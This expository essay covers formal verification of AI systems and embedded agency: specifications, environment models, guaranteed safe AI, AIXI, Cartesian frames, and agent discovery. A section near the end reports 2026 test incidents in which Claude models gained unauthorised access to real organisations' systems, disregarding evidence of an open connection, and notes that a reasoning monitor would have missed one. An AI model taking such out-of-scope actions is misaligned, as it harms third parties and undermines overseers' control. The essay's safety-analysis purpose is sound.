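# Formal verification of AI systems and the problem of embedded agents

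## What a proof about an AI system claims

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to software as large as seL4, an operating-system kernel proved not to crash or perform unsafe operations. Researchers have since tried to extend it to AI systems: neural networks, the machines those networks control, and, mostly in theory so far, agents that rewrite their own programs. In this literature, an agent is any system that perceives an environment and acts in it.

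Research on embedded agency starts from the fact that an agent is a physical object inside the world it acts on. It runs on hardware that can overheat, is far smaller than the surroundings it has to predict, and may be able to change itself. Formal verification needs a line between the system and everything else, and much of the difficulty with embedded agents is in determining whether anyone can draw that line, and where.

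### The parts of the claim

A warehouse robot, for example, might carry shelves along an aisle at up to 2 metres per second. Ten times a second, a small neural network receives the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and the robot's speed, and returns a command to either carry on or brake. Engineers trained the network on recordings of good and bad stops. The warehouse owner wants to know that the robot will never hit anything.

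Before anyone can prove "never hit anything", someone must turn it into a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. One possible specification is that if the robot starts more than 1 metre from the obstacle, the gap between them stays above zero at every later moment. The proof also needs an environment model, a mathematical description of everything outside the system that the proof relies on. Here the model might include the assumptions that the obstacle stands still, that the distance sensor errs by at most 10 centimetres, and that the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second each second. The brakes are part of the environment here because the system being verified is only the network.

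A proof about an AI system claims that system S, run in any environment that fits model E, satisfies property P. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) states this as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ."

At speed v and deceleration b, the robot needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, which is 1 metre at 2 metres per second. Between two readings it covers up to 0.2 metres, and the sensor may overstate the gap by 0.1 metres. Suppose the network always brakes when the reading is 1.3 metres or less. If it doesn't brake, the reading was above 1.3, so the true gap was above 1.2 and will still be above 1 at the next reading. Braking therefore always begins with enough room. The remaining claim concerns only the network, which must output "brake" for every reading up to 1.3 metres and every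 speed up to 2 metres per second.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about the brakes. On a wet floor they might manage only half the assumed deceleration, so the robot would need 2 metres to stop and would crash even though the proof was correct. Russell and colleagues point out that a verified agent can turn out badly either because an assumption about the environment is false or because a requirement fails to capture what people wanted. A network that always brakes, for instance, satisfies the robot's specification but never delivers a shelf. Their own example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps its container and cleans up the same dirt again. They use "verification" for whether the builders built the system right, and "validity" for whether they built the right system. Mathematics cannot settle validity, because nobody has a separate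 formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

### Proof, testing and the proof checker

A team could also test the network on a million pairs of distance and speed and see it brake correctly each time. Those tests are good evidence about the pairs tested, but a neural network's structure doesn't rule out a narrow band of readings between two of them where the output flips. A proof covers the readings in that band as well as the ones the team tested.

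Testing can support a statistical claim, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided road conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold. A proof's guarantee would also stop applying if its environment model assumed that drivers would behave as before. But the proof makes that assumption explicit, so a regulator can dispute it or a program can monitor whether it still holds.

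Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a large case from ordinary software, in which the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude worked from formal specifications derived from fuzz tests, which feed a program generated inputs and wait for it to crash. In the terms used above, S is the code behind 239 entry points to the libraries, and P is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. E consists of a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux system, with inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work found hundreds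 of bugs that fuzzing had missed and that the proofs ran to about 180 million lines.

No person will read 180 million lines, so a program called a proof checker goes through the formal proof step by step and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of the logic. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing an unusually good job for language models, because when a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. He considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, because the checker is small and itself verified. This is nearly right, but he relies on soundness, meaning that whatever the checker accepts is true, and Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians use, has had a soundness bug.

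The problem is more often in the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. It is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, which would expose the mistake. But if a statement is true and merely weaker than intended, Lean can accept its proof and the mistake can go unnoticed. Xena reports that of 290 theorems OpenAI had released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The always-braking robot is a similar case, since its proof is valid and the fault is in the statement it proves.

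### Why a learned component is harder

A programmer could write the braking rule in one line: if the reading is 1.3 metres or less, brake. Larger programs are built from many such pieces, each written for a purpose, so a verifier can attach a requirement to each piece, prove that the piece meets it, and combine the results. The network is a few thousand numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the recordings. Nobody wrote down what any one number was supposed to do, so the verifier has to prove the requirement for the function as a whole.

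The braking network's requirement can be stated precisely in a sentence. If a camera replaces the robot's distance sensor, the requirement becomes something like "brake if there is a person in the picture", and no one has a formal definition of a picture with a person in it. The input space also becomes much larger, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values.

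Training examples are often the only specification for a learned component such as a camera network, and they cover a finite set of inputs, whereas a formal specification covers every possible input. One solution is to specify the behaviour of the whole machine. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" can be stated formally even when there is no formal definition of "recognise a pedestrian", and engineers can work backwards from that requirement to what the camera network must get right.

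The environment is also hard to model, and designers often use learning because they cannot describe it in advance. Russell and colleagues consider this the main difference from conventional software, whose correctness is defined relative to a fixed, known machine. An engineer who does not know how other vehicles will behave can let the model allow any behaviour, but then some allowed behaviour always causes a crash and the verifier reports only false alarms. A more restrictive model needs estimated probabilities and perhaps a model of human behaviour.

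The learned system itself may have tens of millions of parameters and may keep changing after its release. The algorithms that search for proofs must cope with that size. They must also cope with machines that combine digital decisions with continuous motion, and some basic questions about such machines are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. The usual remedy is to split the proof among the components, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that some components have no specification.

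The remaining difficulty is design. It would be better to build the system so that a proof comes with it, for instance by letting a learning algorithm tune a controller only within limits that engineers have already proved safe. Because nobody can specify every environment beforehand, the design also needs a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the proof's assumptions still hold. Machine proof-writing on the scale of Anthropic's makes proofs easier to find, but it helps much less with the specification and the environment model, which people still have to get right.

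### Guaranteed safe AI

The "guaranteed safe AI" framework of Dalrymple and colleagues is the most explicit attempt to state the whole claim for AI systems. It has three components. An environment model, which they call a "world model", describes how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

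Their definition adds conditions on each. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be a bound on the probability of harm rather than a proof of absolute safety. The model must cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

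The formal version generalizes the warehouse claim. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because some uncertainties have no trustworthy probability. If the robot's owner knows only that the brakes slow it at between 2 and 4 metres per second per second, the guarantee has to hold for every value in that range. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number from 0 to 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

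Each component comes in grades, which Dalrymple and colleagues order by how much safety success would bring.

| Component | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model (0–5) | None; assumptions sit unstated in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | None needed; the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
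| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for failures from the outside (4) | A sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

On their account, strong guarantees need a verifier at grade 8 or above. A grade 8 verifier still searches the system's possible states, but with a formula for how much the search has left uncovered. A proof about the braking robot would be at grade 9, with a specification at grade 3.

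The framework can also be used to calculate how much doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the warehouse model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, and the system takes ten steps a second, the property holds for an hour with probability at least about 96 per cent, and for a day with probability at least about 42 per cent. These are lower bounds, and the true probabilities may be much higher, but they show how quickly a small doubt about E can weaken the guarantee from a perfect proof. This is the reason for the proposal to pair the proof with a runtime monitor and a trustworthy backup controller, and to limit how long a system may run before someone verifies it again.

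Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical AI, citing the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but with better engineering theory the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but engineers have no comparable theory for predicting how a trained network will behave on new inputs. Researchers disagree about whether the approach can work for very general systems.

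Its main public funder, the British research agency ARIA, began the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on this less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce verified software and control systems, and has moved £18 million to this work from training models. Ammann also observes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people most need to audit.

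The formal definition assumes that the policy is separate from the world and that the two interact only through the observations the policy receives and the actions it takes.

### Agents inside the world they act on

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the assumption with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. The paper calls such agents dualistic. Emmy, a robot, is by contrast part of the world she is trying to improve, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world.

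The standard mathematical model of a dualistic agent is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible explanation of what it has seen so far. Each explanation is a program, and a program ℓ bits long gets weight 2 to the power of −ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. Under some assumptions, it provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, so no environment it considers could contain it.

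*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers an AIXI agent whose surroundings include another AIXI agent. The true environment is then outside the class that the first agent considers, so any guarantee that assumes realizability (that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses) no longer applies. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) precisely stated several commonly alleged failures of AIXI, for a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations, and set out to prove that they occur.

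Demski and Garrabrant define an embedded agent as one that has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of its environment. Each feature makes a different assumption of an ordinary proof harder to justify.

Without well-defined channels, the interface between the system S and the environment E is unclear. The robot's proof assumes that the environment affects the network only through two numbers, but heat from the motors can slow the processor until it misses a reading. A second robot in the aisle running the same network is a stranger case, because part of the environment then computes the same function as the system.

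An agent smaller than its environment may not satisfy realizability, the assumption that one of its hypotheses is true. If it reasons by ruling out complete descriptions of the world, it cannot store even one correct description. A proof that people write in advance has an advantage over an agent that must learn, because the proof can use a coarse model, such as "deceleration of at least 2", and its conclusion holds as long as reality fits that model.

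The proof assumes that S stays the same, but self-improvement changes S. If the robot retrains its network every night on the day's recordings, the proof covers only the network as it was before retraining. An agent that picks its actions by proof has a separate problem when it reasons about itself, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

Because the agent is made of ordinary parts, it may also fail to behave like the mathematical object in the proof. The network's numbers are stored in a memory chip, and a single flipped bit can change one of them. Demski and Garrabrant worry more about parts that work against each other. An agent that searches for good solutions may create a subsystem with goals of its own, deliberately or by accident.

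"Embedded Agency" warns that the four features are entangled. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts to improve. The braking network has three of the features from the start, since its interface is leaky, it is smaller than its environment, and it runs on ordinary hardware. It does not reason about itself, and only the nightly retraining introduces self-modification.

### Two research programmes on one agenda

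Russell and colleagues discussed these concerns alongside formal verification in an article first published in 2015, which became the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Their long-term priorities for verification included systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession". Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes it difficult for each version to prove the next one trustworthy before handing over to it, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly establish the accuracy of another system much like itself without becoming inconsistent. They did not know whether anyone could overcome this problem, or whether other equally strong verification methods would face it too.

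They also asked for a general theory that links functional specifications to physical states of affairs. "Brake when the reading is 1.3 metres or less" describes a function, while the robot is a collection of circuits, wheels and wiring. With such a theory, an engineer could determine when a physical object counts as carrying out the function. It might also be possible to show rigorously that a machine cannot take certain actions, even if the machine does not fit the standard picture of an agent.

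After each nightly retraining, the warehouse can refuse to install the new network unless it comes with a proof that it obeys the 1.3-metre rule. A checker that never changes can enforce this for years, since the rule is simple and the robot doesn't revise the checker. Gödel's theorem becomes a problem when the robot may also replace the checker.

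## Deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins

Every verification starts with a decision about what counts as the system, what counts as the environment, and through which channels they affect each other. For the warehouse robot, the engineers treated only the braking network as the system, so they had to state as assumptions any properties of the sensor, the brakes and the floor that the proof relies on.

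The engineers could have drawn the boundary elsewhere. If the system includes the sensor, its input is the physical gap, and they have to prove the 10-centimetre error limit instead of assuming it. If it includes the whole robot, they also have to prove properties of the brakes. A larger system needs fewer assumptions about its surroundings, but it contains more parts that nobody can describe exactly.

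### Channels as assumptions

The network brakes whenever the sensor reads 1.3 metres or less, and the robot's proof relates that reading to the true gap by assuming the sensor is off by at most 0.1 metres. The proof holds for every starting gap above 1 metre, every deceleration of at least 2 metres per second per second, and every sequence of errors within the sensor's limit, even one chosen by an adversary. But it covers only the quantities in the model, which don't include temperature.

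Suppose the processor and motors warm the distance sensor, and after an hour of work its readings are 0.3 metres too high. The network receives a reading of 1.31 metres and does not brake, although the true gap is 1.01 metres. A tenth of a second later the gap is 0.81 metres and the reading is 1.11, so the network brakes. The robot needs 1 metre to stop, so it hits the obstacle at almost 0.9 metres per second.

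The proof fails at the step from the sensor reading to the true gap. The network met the proof's requirements, and the brakes worked as assumed. Raising the threshold to 1.5 metres would restore the proof for errors of up to 0.3 metres, but the engineers would need a reason to believe that errors stay within that limit. The sensor's drift depends on how hard the robot has been working, which depends on the network's own commands, so a bench test with the motors off would miss the drift caused by the robot's operation.

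An unlisted channel doesn't invalidate a proof as long as its effects stay within a listed bound. If heat and everything else together never push the error past 0.1 metres, the proof holds even if it doesn't mention heat. A proof that relied on probabilities would be more fragile. If it assumed that errors in successive readings were independent, even a small drift would invalidate it, because a warm sensor errs in the same direction every time.

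### AIXI and its own destruction

AIXI, the idealised agent that weighs every computable environment, is defined with fixed channels for actions, observations and rewards. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes in a sequence of actions and prints an observation and a reward for each one. Suppose AIXI controlled the warehouse robot and could drive it under a descending shelf that would crush the computer running AIXI. One hypothesis might print darkness and zero reward from that moment on, but within that hypothesis AIXI would still be choosing actions. None of the programs represents the computer as the source of AIXI's actions, so none can describe an action that stops AIXI from choosing.

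In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) warn that an agent may take serious risks if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its computing device or memory. The dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* calls this "immortalism" and attributes it to AIXI's lack of a realistic model of itself.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) offers a partial remedy. Some of AIXI's candidate programs run forever without printing the next observation, so the probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 can serve as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. This kind of death adds nothing to the expected reward, so for an agent that maximises reward, it is equivalent to entering a permanent state where the reward is always 0.

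Whether the agent avoids death then depends on the reward scale. Death is the worst possible outcome, or tied for worst, if rewards run from 0 to 1. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that the range becomes −1 to 0, no outcome is better than death, and the paper proves that an agent which knows its true environment will seek it. The same subtraction would not change any decision made by an immortal agent with a fixed time horizon.

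Under this reading, AIXI can represent the end of its observations, and a hypothesis could even link that end to a particular computer being crushed. But AIXI still cannot represent damage short of death. If the shelf crushed only a memory board and left the robot choosing badly, no hypothesis could describe the change in its choices, because every hypothesis takes AIXI's actions as inputs from outside. Orseau and Ring conclude that AIXI cannot predict changes to its own code or memory even in principle. An engineer who uses the same kind of model has the same problem. If the model's only variables are distance, speed and the brake command, the engineer cannot use it to state the requirement "the robot never damages its own computer".

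### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring remove the fixed boundary in two stages. They first define a space-embedded agent, whose code and memory sit inside the environment. At each step, the agent's current program outputs a candidate for the next program, and the environment returns the program that will run, which may be different. In this first stage, a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's program.

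For a space-time-embedded agent, the environment does the computing as well. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program, πₜ its state at step t, and ρ the environment, which gives the probability of each next state. Let u be a utility between 0 and 1 that depends on the whole history, and γₜ the weight given to step t. The value of a history is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

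where the sum runs over every possible πₜ. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value, among those no longer than a set number of bits.

The equation contains no actions or observations. The designers choose π₁, and the environment determines every later πₜ. Once the agent and environment begin to interact, the boundary between them may blur or disappear, and πₜ becomes whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with an agent in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent earns utility for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy it, so the agent's destruction is an ordinary event in the model.

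An environment that contains the agent's code can reward one program differently from all others. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No program can therefore do at least as well as every other program in all environments, so any useful verification guarantee has to restrict the environments it covers.

This work gives verification a definition but no method of proof. A proof about the robot would need a full model of ρ, including the warm processor, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They also concede that their framework may be a step backward for narrow AI, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

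### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames keeps the boundary between agent and environment but allows it to be drawn in many ways on the same world. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of possible environments, and · combines an option a and an environment e into a world a · e. A small frame can be written as a table, such as this one for the robot.

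| | Aisle clear | Obstacle ahead | Obstacle ahead, sensor drifts when warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | stands still | stands still | stands still |
| Brake at 1.3 metres or less | delivers | stops in time | crashes |
| Never brake | delivers | crashes | crashes |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post on the theory, calls a set of worlds "ensurable" if some row lies entirely inside it. This closely matches the verification claim from the previous section, because verifying a system means checking that its row stays inside the safe set in every column. The 1.3-metre rule passes with only the first two columns but fails when the third is added, leaving the robot that never moves as the only safe one. Removing columns never makes an ensurable set unensurable, so leaving out an environment can only make a claim easier to prove.

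A column can also represent a world without the agent. In one of the post's examples, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, but in one environment a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every entry in that column is therefore the same world. The agent cannot ensure that it carries an umbrella, only that it carries one if there is no meteor.

Inputs and outputs are derived from what the agent can observe and control. An agent controls an event if it can both ensure and prevent it. It observes an event if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that acts like the first when the event happens and like the second when it doesn't. The post proves that, except in trivial frames, no agent can observe what it controls. If the robot can decide whether its sensor runs hot today, it cannot treat that event as an input, because the policy "drive hard today if and only if the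 sensor doesn't run hot today" contradicts itself. Once heat from the robot's driving reaches the sensor, an engineer can no longer treat the day's temperature as determined by the environment alone.

Frames can also be used to carry a guarantee from one boundary to another, if there is a morphism from the first frame to the second. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a and f. If option a is safe in every environment in E, then g(a) is safe in every environment in F, because g(a) in f has the same outcome as a in h(f), which the first guarantee covers. So a guarantee that the network is safe with every permitted sensor carries over to a system made of the network and any one of those sensors.

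In a later note, *boundaries vs frames*, Garrabrant describes a "thick" boundary that belongs to both the inside and the outside. Once the boundary's state is fixed, any compatible inside state can occur with any compatible outside state. A proof makes the same assumption about its channels. The assumption fails in the heat problem because heat travels between the inside and the outside without passing through the reading. At a reading of 1.31 metres, the true gap is at least 1.21 metres if the processor is cool, but it can be 1.01 metres if the processor is hot.

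None of this has yet become a verification tool. Garrabrant and colleagues aim their paper at decision theory and formal epistemology. Frames are the same mathematical objects as Chu spaces, which are older. *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (2009) notes that researchers had proposed Chu spaces for hardware verification, among other uses. An engineer can use frames to compare boundaries but still has to fill in the columns.

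### Finding the boundary by experiment

Causal methods could help with the columns. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) defines an agent's "sphere of influence" as the recorded quantities that its actions can affect. A quantity belongs if setting some action to a chosen value changes the quantity's probability distribution at a later time. The experimenter has to set the action rather than just watch, because the robot may work hardest on summer afternoons, when the sensor would be warm anyway. If engineers order hard driving at randomly chosen times and compare the sensor's readings with a tape measure's, they can detect the heat channel, but they will miss any effect on a quantity they didn't record.

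In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use experiments to find out which parts of a system are agents. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse chooses to go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse can learn of the change, it starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

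The algorithm varies how one part of the system works while holding the others fixed, and records which parts respond. From this it infers which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. It provably finds the correct structure under five assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally in every situation.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the boundary includes the process that made it. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone turned its heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Likewise, the trained braking network would keep its 1.3-metre rule if the brakes grew weaker, but the network together with its nightly retraining might learn to brake earlier, and would then count as an agent.

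This approach has corrected a safety analysis. An earlier proposal was to train a content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, to remove its incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this fails if the user model learned from past user data. A change in how people react to recommendations would then change the predicted clicks, and the recommender would adapt. The original diagram didn't show where the user model came from, so it fitted both the safe and unsafe versions.

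For verification, the method can test a proposed boundary before anyone builds a proof on it, especially in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run, but it cannot choose the model's variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable appears as a decision or a goal depends on what else the model includes, and that a coarser description may change whether the algorithm finds an agent.

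### The boundary of a language-model system

A language model seems to have clearly defined input and output channels. During one session, text goes in, text comes out, and the model's parameters stay fixed. A verifier can treat the model as a function from text to probabilities for the next piece of text.

Suppose the warehouse uses a language model to write the robots' daily schedules. A simple program can check the output text to ensure that no schedule contains a speed above 2 metres per second. Whether a robot actually exceeds that speed also depends on the dispatch software that carries out the schedule, and on staff who may override schedules they find too slow. If the model can operate the dispatch software and read the results, its earlier outputs affect its later inputs. A verifier can include the software and the staff in the environment model, but human behaviour is much harder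 to model than a robot's brakes.

Training creates a slower loop. If the supplier trains the next version on the warehouse's records, the current model's schedules help determine what its replacement learns. The recommender's user model depended on past data in the same hidden way. A claim about a language model therefore has to specify a time span as well as a list of channels. It is reasonable to treat the model as separate from its environment over one session, but over a year that includes retraining, the claim no longer refers to a single fixed system.

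### A false boundary in the 2026 security tests

A false assumption about a boundary contributed to four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access. But Anthropic reports in its September 2026 assessment that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and that the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

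The reasoning that the tests were safe was similar in form to a formal proof, though nobody had offered one. The system was a model running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, the environment was a closed network of fictional machines, and the requirement was that nobody outside the network would be harmed. If the network is closed, the requirement holds whatever the model does. This argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the model, but it relies entirely on the network being closed, so it doesn't show that the tests are safe if the network turns out to be open.

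Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company noticed it until a review in July, although the earliest of the four incidents dates from January. Anthropic says one measure that could have helped was checking every path to the internet before the tests began. The network's configuration is also much easier to verify than the model's behaviour.

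The models encountered evidence that the boundary was false. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread that evidence. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with edited evidence, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed this incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A runtime monitor for this assumption should test the connection directly, for instance by trying to reach an outside address, rather than rely on the agent's account of where it is.

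Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an accurate boundary would not have been enough. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions. In Anthropic's own tests, none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, and the company thinks a clear statement would probably have kept the models off the internet.

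## Writing the specification

An instruction such as "touch only the machines on this list" is an informal specification. A person or a language model can follow it, but a verifier needs a formula about quantities in the environment model. To write one, an engineer has to choose which quantities to name, what must be true of them, and when.

### From a requirement to a formula

For the braking robot, let d be the distance to the obstacle ahead, in metres. "Never hit anything" then becomes

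d > 1 → □(d > 0).

The arrow means "if … then". The box comes from temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and means "at every moment from now on". The formula means that if the gap starts above 1 metre, it stays above zero forever.

The formula covers fewer cases than the sentence it came from. Because d measures only the gap ahead, a robot that reverses into a worker satisfies the formula. So does a robot that starts 0.9 metres from an obstacle and drives into it, since an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. The warehouse owner might accept both limits, but someone has to notice them first.

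This formula is a safety property, meaning it requires that something bad never happens. If the robot violates it, the gap reaches zero at some moment, and a recording up to that moment proves the violation regardless of what the robot does afterwards.

The owner also wants deliveries. That calls for a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens:

□(ordered → ◇delivered).

The diamond means "now or at some later moment", so the formula means that whenever someone orders a shelf, the robot eventually delivers it. The robot that always brakes violates this formula, but no finite recording can prove it, because the shelf could still arrive after the recording ends. A runtime monitor can therefore catch a violation of a safety property as it happens, but it can never be certain that a robot has violated a liveness property.

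A well-built robot also fails this formula if an obstacle blocks the aisle forever, which the environment model allows. The engineer has to add an assumption about the aisle:

◇□clear → □(ordered → ◇delivered).

The robot must now deliver every order only if the aisle stays clear from some moment on. "Eventually" still has no deadline, so a delivery in a hundred years would count. The owner would do better to ask for delivery within ten minutes of any order, provided the aisle stays clear for those ten minutes. The deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because a ten-minute recording is now enough to show a violation.

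Some requirements, such as "the chance of a collision in the warehouse is below one in a million", describe all possible runs together rather than any single run. Checking them therefore requires a probability calculation over all possible runs.

### Requirements with no agreed formula

If the robot uses a camera, the engineer might try to write "brake when there is a pedestrian ahead" as a condition on pixels. A rule about tall shapes with a head-sized patch on top would miss a crouching worker and stop the robot for a coat stand. The engineer could add exceptions for these cases, but the rule could still fail in cases no one had thought of.

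A longer list of rules would not solve the whole problem, because a worker and a life-size photograph of that worker can produce the same pixels, and any formula over pixels gives the same result for both. The image is only evidence of whether a person is in the aisle.

A requirement on the whole machine can be written without mentioning pixels. If p is the distance to the nearest person, the formula is □(p > 0). But the proof then needs an assumption that connects p to the camera, such as "whenever a person stands within 3 metres, the camera network detects them". A team can only estimate how often this assumption holds, by testing the network on labelled pictures. The proof shows that the rest of the robot behaves correctly when the camera network is right.

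### Harm to other systems

A requirement that the robot harm nothing outside itself is even harder to specify. Suppose the robot reports each delivery over the internet to a supplier's stock database. Engineers know how to specify and prove that the robot's software never writes outside its own memory, because this concerns only the program's states. But whether the robot's messages damage the supplier's database also depends on what the database does with them.

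Critics of provably safe AI made this point in 2024. An old database server somewhere may have an undiscovered bug that could be triggered by a sequence of individually valid, harmless-looking messages. To prove the robot safe, a verifier would have to show that the robot can never send such a sequence, but it cannot identify those sequences without the server's code. The server's manual is no substitute, because a bug makes the server behave differently from how the manual describes. The supplier's server may also pass data to other machines, so the proof would need a model of every system that the robot's messages could affect, directly or indirectly.

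If the servers may behave in any way at all, only a robot that sends nothing passes, for the same reason as with other vehicles on a road. The engineer could instead assume that every server handles valid messages correctly, which makes the proof easy but rules out the bug that caused the worry.

Specifications are easier to write for software, since engineers can copy a server exactly and run it as often as they like. If the AI system controls a machine that synthesises DNA, the affected system is human biology, which nobody has completely described.

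The argument holds against the requirement as stated, but not against narrower ones. Engineers could prove that the robot contacts only the supplier's address, uses only four message formats, and sends at most one message a second, which is a safety property of the robot alone. This requirement would rule out many ways of causing harm, but an unlucky sequence of permitted messages could still crash the server.

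In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy human-specified requirements, and argue that no other path guarantees control. In answer to the critics, Omohundro described a more limited aim of verifying the infrastructure that an AI system might attack. Under this approach, the supplier would replace its old database with one that provably keeps working whatever messages arrive. The proof needs no model of the robot because it covers every possible sender. The supplier has to understand only its own server, whereas the robot's makers would have needed to understand every server the robot could reach.

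Omohundro also argues for designing systems so that they are easy to verify. He points out that engineers choose which programs to build, in reply to the common objection that verification cannot work in general because no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. If nobody can predict how long a search will take, the designer can stop it after one second and switch to a safe default, which makes the time limit easy to prove. Similarly, he would have the infrastructure accept an untrusted AI system's designs and commands only when they came with a proof that they obeyed the rules, and a trusted checker would examine the proof.

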